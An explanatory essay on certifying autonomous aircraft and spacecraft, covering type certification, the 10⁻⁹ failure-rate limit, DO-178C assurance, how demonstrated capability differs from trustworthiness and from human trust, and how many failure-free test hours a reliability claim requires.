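# Certifying autonomous aircraft and spacecraft: demonstrated capability, trustworthiness and trust

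## What certification is, and why autonomy makes it harder

Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on a body of evidence, that a design or system meets the requirements for its use. Civil aviation authorities certify each new type of airliner before it enters service. Armed forces have their own arrangements for military aircraft, and space agencies mostly work mission by mission. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, stress that the judgement is legal, not scientific. An independent body checks whether a system complies with regulations. It draws on standards, usually written by expert panels, for guidance on how a builder can prove compliance.

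An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a goal, within authority that people have delegated to it, without moment-to-moment human control. When a company or agency submits an autonomous aircraft or spacecraft for certification, three separate questions arise: what the machine has done successfully in tests (its capability), whether it will dependably do what its intended use requires without causing harm (its trustworthiness), and whether the people around it are willing to depend on it (their trust). Certification authorities developed their present methods for machines with a trained person in charge.

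### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

NASA, the US space agency, defines automation as running a machine or process by a pre-planned set of instructions, and autonomy as the capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites both definitions and proposes a scale for how ready autonomous technology is for use in space. An autopilot that holds the heading a pilot has set is automation. A small drone at NASA's Langley Research Center acted more autonomously. On its way to set down a scientific sensor, it met a utility pole that was not on any map, planned a new path and carried on. It did the same on the way home when another drone crossed its route. *ATTRACTOR*, an account by Allen, Alexandrov and Puig-Navarro of a NASA project on trustworthy autonomous teams, reports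 that the mission ran several times without human intervention.

Autonomy also varies in degree. Fisher and colleagues distinguish its level, which is how far a human operator can stop attending to the machine, from its scope, which is how much the machine handles by itself. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner that navigates a room and schedules the cleaning to suit the household has greater scope than one that only navigates. Designers often achieve a high level of autonomy by keeping its scope narrow. A regulator therefore learns little from the word "autonomous" in an application unless the applicant also states which decisions the machine makes.

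A machine can have either autonomy or artificial intelligence (AI) without the other. At an industry forum covered by Aerospace America, Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the air-taxi company Joby, described autonomy as a set of behaviours and AI as one way to implement them. NASA's Natasha Neogi added that the space industry has already run autonomous systems without AI. Engineers can, for instance, use ordinary rules to program a spacecraft to detect an internal fault, protect its vital functions and wait for guidance from Earth. A neural network used to find cracks in inspection photographs has AI without autonomy, because its behaviour comes from fitting to data (machine learning) but it doesn't control anything.

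### How an authority approves a civil aircraft

The central document is the type certificate. The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that by issuing it, the authority states that an applicant has demonstrated that a type design complies with all applicable requirements. The type design includes the drawings and specifications that define the product, so the certificate covers the design rather than a particular machine. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate to fly.

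The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in four steps, described in its *Aircraft certification*. First, the company presents its project, and the requirements in force on the date of application become the certification basis. Second, the company proposes a certification programme, which gives the means of compliance for each requirement, that is, the analysis, simulation, ground test or flight test it intends to use to show that the design complies. The programme must also address novel or unusual features. In the third and longest step, the company demonstrates compliance while EASA's experts read documents and witness tests, in more detail where the risk is higher. Fourth, EASA issues the certificate if the evidence satisfies its experts. The company has five years to get a large aircraft certified on the agreed basis, with extensions if necessary.

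American practice is similar. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a section of the online federal code, also ties the certification basis to the date of application and allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to add special conditions. That power matters for autonomous aircraft because the existing requirements barely cover machines that take over a pilot's decisions.

Section 25.1309 of the US rules for large aeroplanes is the most important requirement for the safety of onboard systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply with it. Engineers list every failure condition, meaning every harmful state of the aeroplane that failures or errors could cause, and classify each one by severity. The severity determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

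| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
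| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, is an average. Engineers predict how many times the failure condition will occur over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type, then divide that number by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aeroplanes and each flies 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 50 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about one chance in twenty of ever occurring. That is far too rare for a flight-test programme to measure. Regardless of this average, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, unless the failure is so implausible that any knowledgeable person would rule it out, or could do harm only in extremely remote circumstances.

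The number has a rather improvised history, which the FAA recounts. In the 1960s the British authority, preparing to certify Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up the probability of every such condition on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share:

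10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat the values as accident-rate goals, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In practice, the figure constrains design alongside engineering judgement. It does not measure how safe a given aeroplane is.

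### Mistakes in the design itself

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break, but a mistake in a requirement or a line of code is present in every aircraft from the first day and causes harm when particular circumstances arise. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex, interconnected systems, because nobody can determine all the states the system could enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It relies instead on development assurance, the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected its errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous when the possible consequences of an error are worse.

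Three industry documents carry most of the load. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from functions and requirements to the finished design. For the safety assessment it refers engineers to *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), from the same standards body. The methods there include fault trees, in which an analyst starts from a dangerous outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Software teams then follow DO-178C. (A sister document, DO-254, covers electronic hardware.)

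The safety assessment assigns each piece of software one of five assurance levels, from A to E, according to what its failure could do. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The level determines how rigorously developers must build and test the software. In *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) expected software that flies an aircraft autonomously to need level A. The requirements consist of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that a team has met them, according to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*.

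SAE International released ARP4754B and ARP4761A on 20 December 2023, but the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still active, formally recognises the older ARP4754A. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide, reports that most civil programmes under way still use the older version. However, the FAA's 2024 guidance on section 25.1309 refers readers to the latest version. An applicant would benefit from agreeing early with the authority on which revision to use.

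All this work involves two kinds of checking, which NASA distinguishes in its Systems Engineering Handbook. Verification checks whether the team built the product right by comparing it with its approved requirements. Validation checks whether they built the right product, which requires realistic conditions and typical users. If the requirements are wrong, a machine can meet all of them and still fail the people who need it.

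### How space differs

No authority issues a general type certificate for spacecraft, but several narrower approvals each cover part of what one would. In the same handbook, NASA distinguishes qualification from certification. In qualification, engineers run part of the verification programme at the extremes of the expected environment to show that the design will work there with margin. In certification, the certifying authority audits all the evidence and decides whether the design is fit for flight. A design can therefore pass its qualification tests and still not be certified, for instance because other evidence is weak. Each unit built also goes through acceptance tests, which check its workmanship against the qualified design.

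Hobbs and colleagues also list the label "flight proven", for a system whose documented results in real missions verify that it meets its requirements. The label records a success and does not involve an audit.

For spacecraft that carry people, NASA's human-rating standards add requirements for fault tolerance, crew controls, ways to abort a flight and recovery from hazardous situations. The certificate covers the entire crewed system. NASA's procedural requirements base it on reference missions, so it applies to a stated use. When NASA planned to buy crew transport from private companies, it based its certification on the same requirements and limited it to NASA missions. In the United States, commercial operators also get launch licences from the FAA, which decides mainly on the risk to the public and to property. A launch licence does not establish that the spacecraft will do its job.

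### Three assumptions under strain

Allen and colleagues say that much of traditional safety engineering remains valid for autonomous systems, but that some of its assumptions become doubtful. They discuss the assumptions that engineers know the boundaries within which a system will operate and that the design stays fixed once they have checked it. A third assumption, from software practice, is that engineers can trace behaviour to written requirements.

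Conventional certification uses explicit operating boundaries. The FAA judges whether equipment functions properly within the envelope in the aeroplane's flight manual and in outside conditions that crews can reasonably expect, such as turbulence and lightning, up to a severity set by standards and precedent. Engineers know roughly where control is lost. A neural network that interprets camera images may have no such boundary. Changing a few pixels, too slightly for a human eye to notice, can make the network badly misclassify an image, and Allen and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to predict which changes will do this. Autonomous systems without machine learning have a milder version of this problem. Hobbs and colleagues observe that an autonomous system must act appropriately across a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances, which its designers must anticipate.

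Traceability is central to DO-178C. An engineer should be able to start from any requirement and find the code and tests that answer it, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement it serves. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* dates this two-way tracing, and the practice of deriving tests from requirements, to the standard's previous version. Learned components need their own rules because training a neural network produces numerical weights, and no one can name the requirement behind any one of them.

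The authority lacks a written requirement to check the system's behaviour against, and this seems to be the main difficulty. Rivera and Dietrich instead attribute the difficulty to nondeterminism. They write that current standards require verification of every output, and that a nondeterministic system has too many possible outputs to check. But the FAA already accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, which is why it relies on development assurance. A trained network whose weights no longer change can also give the same output for the same input every time, and the panel in Aerospace America listed "all AI is non-deterministic" as a myth.

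Existing certification practice depends on the design staying fixed. NASA verifies and qualifies a design once, "as long as the design doesn't change". When someone modifies a certified aeroplane, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the safety analysis. The assessment may lead to a short statement that the old analysis still holds, or to a whole new plan for showing compliance. A machine that keeps learning in service changes its own design between flights.

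According to Rivera and Dietrich, most developers intend to certify a frozen version of the software, collect flight data, train a better version and certify again, a process that often takes years and millions of dollars. Allen and colleagues object that freezing may defeat the purpose where a system needs to adapt. Freezing gives the authority a stable version to examine, but it doesn't make the network's boundaries easier to find or supply the missing requirements.

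### The human who absorbed the rest

Until now a trained human has dealt with whatever the designers did not foresee, and certification relies on that person. An applicant may count a pilot's response as part of the defence against a failure if the crew will recognise the warning and can respond without exceptional skill or an excessive workload. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so the analysis assumes that the crew will take any reasonable action. The severity classes also refer to the crew. A minor failure calls only for actions well within their capabilities, and a hazardous one can leave them too overloaded to perform their tasks accurately. Those parts of the definitions do not apply when nobody is on the flight deck.

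Authorities accept pilots on evidence that they would consider weak for a machine. A pilot trains, passes a series of tests and returns for periodic refreshers, but neither the pilot nor the instructor knows the biological mechanisms behind the pilot's decisions. Allen and colleagues note that experience shows this approach works on average. They argue that a machine's designers must explicitly know all its mechanisms and their uncertainties, because the machine copies a human's capacity to decide but not the biology that may allow a person to adapt in a difficult moment.

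The pilot is still an imperfect standard. Rivera and Dietrich call the practice of handing control back to the crew when automation fails "not a robust approach to safety", because people are not always reliable backups and sometimes cause the problem. They also point out that pilots differ widely in ability, which makes it hard to decide how good a replacement has to be. The FAA's analysis does not quantify what the pilot contributes, so it gives authorities no figure that an autonomous replacement must match.

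## Capability, trustworthiness and trust told apart

Without such a figure, an authority has to state in words what it wants from a machine that takes over a pilot's decisions, and engineers use the available words in different ways. Danette Allen, who co-led NASA's ATTRACTOR project, drew the main distinction in a conference abstract, *Serious Gaming for Building a Basis of Certification via Trust and Trustworthiness* (Allen, 2018). She describes trustworthiness as an attribute of a cyber-physical system (computers and software joined to the machinery they sense and control), and engineers need measures suited to the context to prove it. Trust is an attribute of the participating agents, who acquire it over many interactions with a system that behaves well and makes its reasons visible.

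Trustworthiness and trust call for different investigations. Engineers can assess whether a landing system is trustworthy by examining its design and testing it, but they have to study the people who work with it to find out whether anyone trusts it.

Allen, however, does not separate trustworthiness from capability. In the abstract, "proving capability, or trustworthiness" is a single component of certification, and perceived capability is a component of trust. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, similarly labels one axis of a chart "Automation capability (trustworthiness)". This causes few problems in their field, because they mean the automation's true capability, and an experimenter who programs a simulated machine to fail one time in ten knows what that is. A certifying authority doesn't know the true capability of an applicant's machine, and must judge how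 it will perform in service from a record of how it performed in tests.

### From test results to the intended use

Suppose a company builds an uncrewed cargo aeroplane that lands using a camera. A neural network finds the runway in each image and calculates the aeroplane's position relative to it, and the flight controls use that position to steer. The company wants to serve forty regional airfields, day and night, all year. So far the aeroplane has landed 300 times, always safely, at one desert airfield in clear daylight.

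Those landings demonstrate a capability only at that airfield in clear daylight. Trustworthiness also concerns landings that nobody has tried, such as on wet tarmac at night or with a low sun shining into the camera. If the network has learned only to look for a dark strip on pale ground, it could land perfectly every time in the desert and miss a runway covered in snow.

Successful tests are also weak evidence of what a machine won't do. Allen and colleagues, in their later account of ATTRACTOR, define trustworthiness as the property that ensures a system performs as intended and abstains from unintended actions. A safe landing shows that the aeroplane can land, but not that it will never mistake a straight, well-lit road for a runway. Caution isn't enough either. An aeroplane that landed only at the desert airfield would do no harm at the other 39, but it would not be trustworthy for the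 company's purpose, because it would never deliver cargo to them.

*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the research organisation MITRE, defines trustworthiness as a system's "real competency" to perform its functions, given how much authority people have granted it and what its actions could cause. Hobbs and colleagues adopt this definition for spacecraft. The competency is real in that it exists whether or not anyone can observe or measure it. Because the definition includes authority and consequences, an aeroplane with the same software can be trustworthy for one job and not for another. For example, it might be trustworthy enough to choose its own approach to a runway by the sea but not to one beside a school, where a crash could harm more people.

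MITRE's conclusion is less careful. MITRE advises that trust should not exceed trustworthiness, then restates this as a rule that a system's authority should correspond to its demonstrated competency. Demonstrated competency differs from trustworthiness whenever tests have missed something. Regulators can apply only the second rule, and the FAA set a precedent for it by letting airlines fly twin-engine aeroplanes farther from diversion airports as confidence in the engines grew. But because the evidence is incomplete, a regulator that follows this rule can still grant a machine more authority than its trustworthiness justifies.

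NASA's *Autonomy Teaming & TRAjectories for Complex Trusted Operational Reliability* (2019), a set of slides from ATTRACTOR, describes trustworthiness as "assurance that system does what is required and not what is prohibited". Assurance is somebody's justified confidence. Taken literally, this description implies that an aeroplane would become more trustworthy when an inspector finished reading the test reports, even though the aeroplane had not changed.

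### Three definitions of trust

Writers on autonomous aircraft and spacecraft draw on several definitions of trust from different fields. Allen and colleagues wrote theirs for search-and-rescue teams of people and machines. Lee and See reviewed research on people who work with automation. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust with colleagues and managers in mind.

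| Source | What trust is | Whom or what one can trust |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | The degree of willingness to accept another participant's direction or advice, which one then acts on | A person or machine in the same system |
| Lee and See | The attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal, when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable | A person or a piece of automation that acts on someone's behalf |
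| Mayer and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it | An identifiable party that one perceives as acting by its own will |

Lee and See call trust an attitude, and the other two call it a willingness. Lee and See chose their word deliberately, following a psychological framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on trust in AI, reconciles their definition with Mayer's by treating willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. Someone who supervises the cargo aeroplane from the ground might have the same opinion of its camera on a calm morning and a stormy night, but be willing to leave the landing to it only on the calm morning.

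Allen and colleagues also wanted to cover machines that trust other machines. A drone has no attitudes, but its programmers can set the conditions under which it will accept another drone's map. In practice, they set a threshold of certainty, which Allen and colleagues consider unavoidable but insufficient. If a system must be 80 per cent certain that a person is crossing the street, it cannot safely conclude at 79.9 per cent that nobody is there.

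Mayer and colleagues name three things that lead one person to trust another:

- **Ability** is the group of skills, competencies and characteristics that give the other party influence in a specific domain.
- **Benevolence** is how far one believes that the other party wants to do one good, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- **Integrity** is the perception that the other party adheres to principles one finds acceptable.

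They call these the factors of trustworthiness, but in their model what matters is how the trusting person perceives each one. MITRE uses "trustworthiness" to mean a property of the machine. A survey that finds high trustworthiness in Mayer's sense has measured opinion, and an authority should not treat it as evidence of trustworthiness in MITRE's sense.

Benevolence and integrity are awkward to apply to machines. Lee and See replace Mayer's three factors with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Hobbs and colleagues keep the word benevolence but describe it as the belief that the other party will act in support of one's goals, whereas Mayer and colleagues required a belief that the party wants to. The looser wording lets the model cover a spacecraft but leaves out motive, which many philosophers regard as central to trust.

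### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The cargo aeroplane's supervisor may trust the camera and still fly the approach by remote control, because there is no time to engage the automatic landing or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Hobbs and colleagues report that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it.

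People also rely on what they distrust when they have no alternative. Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but with suspicion. An island clinic whose medicines arrive only by cargo aeroplane would be in a similar position. An authority therefore cannot infer trust from usage figures, since supervisors may have used a system for a thousand hours because they trust it or because they were too busy to do without it.

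Mayer's definition of trust allows monitoring, so a supervisor can trust the camera and still keep checking it. Some philosophers would disagree. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports their argument that a person who monitors something cannot be betrayed by it. Mayer's definition is more useful here. Monitoring equipment is part of the job in aviation, so a definition that excluded it would leave very little trust to study.

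### The cargo aeroplane with one property at a time

Suppose the aeroplane is as first described, with 300 desert landings and a network that looks for dark strips, and supervisors at the northern airfields have read the test conditions and do not want it there. The aeroplane has capability, but it is not trustworthy for the proposed use and nobody trusts it. The authority should refuse approval for the forty airfields. It could consider approving only daylight flights to the desert airfield, since the aeroplane may be trustworthy for those. The 300 landings would be part of the evidence.

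Now suppose the engineers add a second, independent way of finding the runway, and a monitor that abandons the approach if the two disagree. Suppose also that this version would land safely at all forty airfields, and often enough to keep the business going, but that none has flown yet and air traffic controllers oppose it. This aeroplane is trustworthy, but nobody has the evidence to say so yet. The case depends on capability meaning what engineers have demonstrated, because every trustworthy machine has the underlying ability. The authority should withhold the certificate and tell the company what evidence is missing, without declaring the aeroplane unsafe.

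The controllers might stay wary even after certification. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), on which MITRE based its definitions, concludes that verification, validation and certification are necessary but not sufficient to make stakeholders trust advanced autonomous systems. It cites a 2011 study in which 63 per cent of the public would support autonomous aircraft with no pilot on board for cargo, but only 8 per cent would support them for passengers. Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the same failure would kill more people on a passenger flight.

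In the third version, the manufacturer is famous for its crewed aeroplanes, and cargo dispatchers who have watched one polished video are already planning schedules around the new model. The model has made no test landings, and its network estimates height incorrectly over wet tarmac. The dispatchers trust the aircraft, but it is not trustworthy and has not demonstrated that it can land. The authority should refuse approval and get the facts to the dispatchers quickly, because people who trust such an aircraft are the most likely to use it where it could hurt someone.

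Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. A dispatcher might trust a sound aeroplane because its paintwork resembles that of an older model with a good record. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, philosophers would call this trust well-grounded, because the aeroplane is trustworthy, but not justified. The dispatcher would trust the aeroplane just as much after a bad software update. Allen and colleagues want people to have "rational trust" in safety-critical systems, which means trusting only trustworthy systems, though they accept that someone with no other option may have to act on a doubtful one. An authority can help by having the company tell operators how the aeroplane performs in each set of conditions, and update them after every change.

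According to the NASA slides, unjustified mistrust reduces a system's trustworthiness. Suppose the aeroplane is trustworthy and has the test record to prove it, but the supervisor takes over every landing and flies it less well than the camera would. If trust belongs to people and trustworthiness to the system, whether mistrust can have this effect depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Allen's 2018 abstract assigns trustworthiness to the cyber-physical system. Allen and colleagues later assign it to the cyber-physical-human system, which includes the operators, and a supervisor who intervenes needlessly makes that larger system less safe.

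An applicant should therefore have to state which boundary it is using when it claims trustworthiness. In the supervisor's case, the authority could accept the evidence about the machine and still require changes to the supervisor's training, displays or power to intervene.

### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers would deny that any version of the aeroplane was trustworthy. Their argument runs as follows:

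1. A trustworthy party does what others count on it to do out of goodwill towards them, or because it has a commitment or obligation to them.
2. A machine has no goodwill and cannot take on commitments or obligations.
3. Therefore a machine cannot be trustworthy. At best it is reliable.

The first premise goes back to Baier, who was writing about people. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they depended on his habits and not on his goodwill. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, gives the example of a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday. We would not say that the burglar trusts her as a patient trusts a doctor of fifteen years' standing. Other philosophers base trust on commitment instead of goodwill. On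 Katherine Hawley's account, summarised in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), to trust someone is to believe that they have made a commitment and will do what they ought to do.

For the second premise, Hatherley considers an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, who then dies. Blaming the system would be misguided, and people would instead blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. So the system cannot bear the obligation that trust would place on it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI with a list of the components of trust. AI meets three of them, because people can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray them, and it lacks the motives that trust requires. Some theorists accept a "rational" account, in which trust is simply a prediction that the other party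 will perform. AI satisfies that account, but Ryan classes the account as a theory of reliance rather than trust.

Ryan and Hatherley were both responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan worries that in practice this language leads people to think of machines as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. Hatherley prefers the phrase "reliable AI".

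Engineers can answer that the first premise is false of the word as they define it. MITRE's definition and that of Allen and colleagues do not mention motives, so a machine can satisfy them. On this reply, the dispute over trustworthiness is largely about words. Hatherley's substitute, "reliable", is also too weak, because a network that misreads every wet runway in the same way is consistent and, in one ordinary sense, reliable. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point about a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they will not risk bringing bad news. An authority that asked only for "reliable" machines would have to add that they must do what is required and avoid harm, which is the functional definition of trustworthiness.

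Redefinition works less well for trust, because engineers cannot determine people's attitudes by redefining a word. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, and that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. But they argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh speaks of "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to us as social partners. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adopts a broader sense of "trust" but still warns against treating machines as human. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that most participants in the debate think trusting an AI could involve more than relying on a boat to stay afloat, but finds it unclear what else is involved. An authority can leave that question open, because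 the supervisor's attitude to the camera affects who flies the landing, whatever that attitude is called.

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), another reply, accepts the argument but holds that people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. The supervisor would rely on the camera, while trusting the company to report faults and the authority to have checked the evidence. This fits certification well, because a company, unlike a neural network, can make and break commitments. It also addresses Ryan's worry about responsibility. If the aeroplane missed a runway, investigators would have to ask who trained the network, who approved it and who sent the aeroplane out in the snow.

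## What successful demonstrations and failure-free hours can prove

NASA's Langley Research Center flew a small drone on a two-flight mission. On the first flight, it carried a sensor to a spot that a scientist had picked in real time. On the second, it went back, landed precisely and collected the sensor. The drone had no GPS or other outside source of position, and during the mission it flew past an unmapped utility pole. Allen and colleagues report that the team placed the obstacles deliberately and that the onboard software worked out the route in flight. The flights showed that a small drone could do all this by itself, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted beforehand.

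In a harder project, NASA and MIT flew drones under the tree canopy in Langley's woods to practise searching for a missing person. Trees interfere with GPS, so each drone had to estimate its position from its own sensors while steering around trunks and undergrowth, looking for people and keeping enough energy to get out. The drones exchanged compressed maps when they were in radio contact, and used distinctive groups of trees to recognise when they had returned to a mapped place. The team tested the system in simulation and then in flight.

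NASA planned to combine its work in a final demonstration, a fifteen-step search for a lost child. Some drones would search the woods while another entered a cluttered building, reported that it could not fit through a small opening and handed the search over to a ground rover, which would find the child under a desk. The team held rehearsals and flight-tested the subsystems, but the COVID pandemic delayed the integrated flight indefinitely. NASA therefore had flight evidence for many of the parts but not for the complete mission, including the handover from drone to rover. Allen and colleagues concluded that the system was feasible, a modest claim that fits this evidence.

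A feasible system can still fail often. A drone that failed on a quarter of its missions would still have about one chance in eighteen of completing the sensor mission ten times out of ten. More flights would narrow the uncertainty, but only about how the drone handles the obstacles the team chose. The failure rate in use is an average over everything the drone will meet, weighted by how often it meets it. One pole and one intruding drone do not represent that range, so a drone that could not see power lines might have passed every time.

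### Licensing a machine like a pilot

Authorities license pilots based on training and check flights, without understanding how their brains work, so perhaps a machine that passes the same tests should get a licence too.

Fisher and colleagues suggest listing what a human licence assesses and working out how to assess each item in software. For example, a pilot must know how to read Notices to Airmen, which warn of temporary hazards. Software would have to apply the notices, not just store them, so an examiner would need scenarios that test this, such as a flight whose nearest runway has just closed. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) says an AI system that replaces a pilot should do at least as well as a person in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and in unforeseen situations. Its suggested model is the rating scales that test pilots have used for decades.

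*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a more detailed example for road vehicles, the Driver Licensing Test. Its designers considered situations such as another car cutting in, calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision from each starting position, and compared the results with records of human braking. A case is trivial if most drivers brake that hard anyway, high-risk if fewer than 1 per cent do, and infeasible if it requires harder braking than any observed in people. The test leaves out the trivial and infeasible cases and samples the high-risk ones most densely. An examiner can therefore say how difficult each case was, but the pass rate is not an accident rate, because hard cases come up far more often in the test than on the road.

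Allen and colleagues object that a check flight examines only the "tip of the iceberg" and relies on much that goes unstated. Examiners don't test whether a candidate who handles a simulated engine failure correctly also knows that smoke in the cabin is bad or that a child on the runway is not a shadow, because practically every adult knows these things. A neural network could handle the engine failure perfectly without knowing any of them. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that licensing assumes human characteristics it doesn't assess.

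*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes the same point about driving tests. A road test barely tests judgement, but a minimum age and a period of supervised instruction cover it indirectly, and licensing authorities have long experience of how people mature. No comparable test exists for the maturity of a machine's judgement. A short examination works for people because those who pass it usually have other abilities that it doesn't measure, but somebody would first have to show that the same is true of machines.

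Naval aviation approves aircraft and pilots separately, according to the dissertation *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*. Engineers assess the aircraft's risks and clear it for flight on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. The pilot's qualification depends largely on a commanding officer's trust in that person's decisions when something goes wrong. An autonomous aircraft has no qualified pilot, so the engineers' assumption no longer holds.

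Supporters of licensing can reply that examiners should test the hidden abilities directly. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with autonomous machines, has argued that driverless cars should pass a vision test, according to the blog post *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018). California requires human drivers to pass one, but not the software that combines a car's radar, laser and ultrasound readings. A vision test for machines seems sensible, and an aviation version could check whether a landing system can detect a wet runway at dusk, but it would help only with the abilities that examiners thought to list.

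Another reply is to grant a narrow licence and widen it as evidence accumulates. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), from IDA, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, explores licensing because comprehensive testing is impractical for systems whose behaviour changes over time. In another account of the scheme, IDA says the authority would license a system only within the operating limits that testing had identified, and sometimes only for particular pairings of person and machine. This avoids treating success in one setting as proof of general competence. Allen and colleagues would also keep the repeated checks that licensed pilots undergo throughout their careers.

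Machines have an advantage over human pilots in certification because they can be tested thousands of times. But a fault in a network is present in every aircraft that carries it, whereas a pilot's blind spot affects only the aircraft that pilot is flying. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Cummings describes a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's driverless cars stopped and waited to hear from their remote operators, leaving the city gridlocked.

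*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines like driving exams may do more than technical checklists to build trust. That may be right, but an exam could reassure people whether or not it detects dangerous machines. An authority that treats a pass as evidence of trustworthiness has to know what the pass implies about failures in service. If it can't apply what it knows about human beings to the machine, it needs many more tests than it would for a person, and it can calculate how many.

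### How many clean hours a claim needs

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r times per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why the assumption is reasonable even for software, which doesn't wear out. A program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, but inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world. If each input has a small chance p of triggering a fault, and K inputs arrive every hour, failures occur at random at an hourly rate of about r = Kp.

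To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

exp(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and t ≈ 3/r.

| Clean hours | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 per 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 hours |
| 3 million (1,000 aircraft for a year, at 3,000 hours each) | 1 per million hours |
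| 3 billion (the same fleet for 1,000 years) | 1 per billion hours |

The last row shows the civil limit for a catastrophic failure condition. All the figures assume the best case, in which the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4.7/r hours instead of 3/r, and if it fails twice, about 6.3/r.

By the same arithmetic, the cargo aeroplane's 300 safe landings in the desert support an upper limit of about one failure per 100 landings in the same conditions. An aeroplane that failed at that rate and landed four times a day would have a failure every 25 days on average.

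Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular system is better than the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95 per cent.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli estimated how long a tester would wait to see one failure in an ultrareliable system, which they define as one that fails less than once in ten million hours. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a project can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

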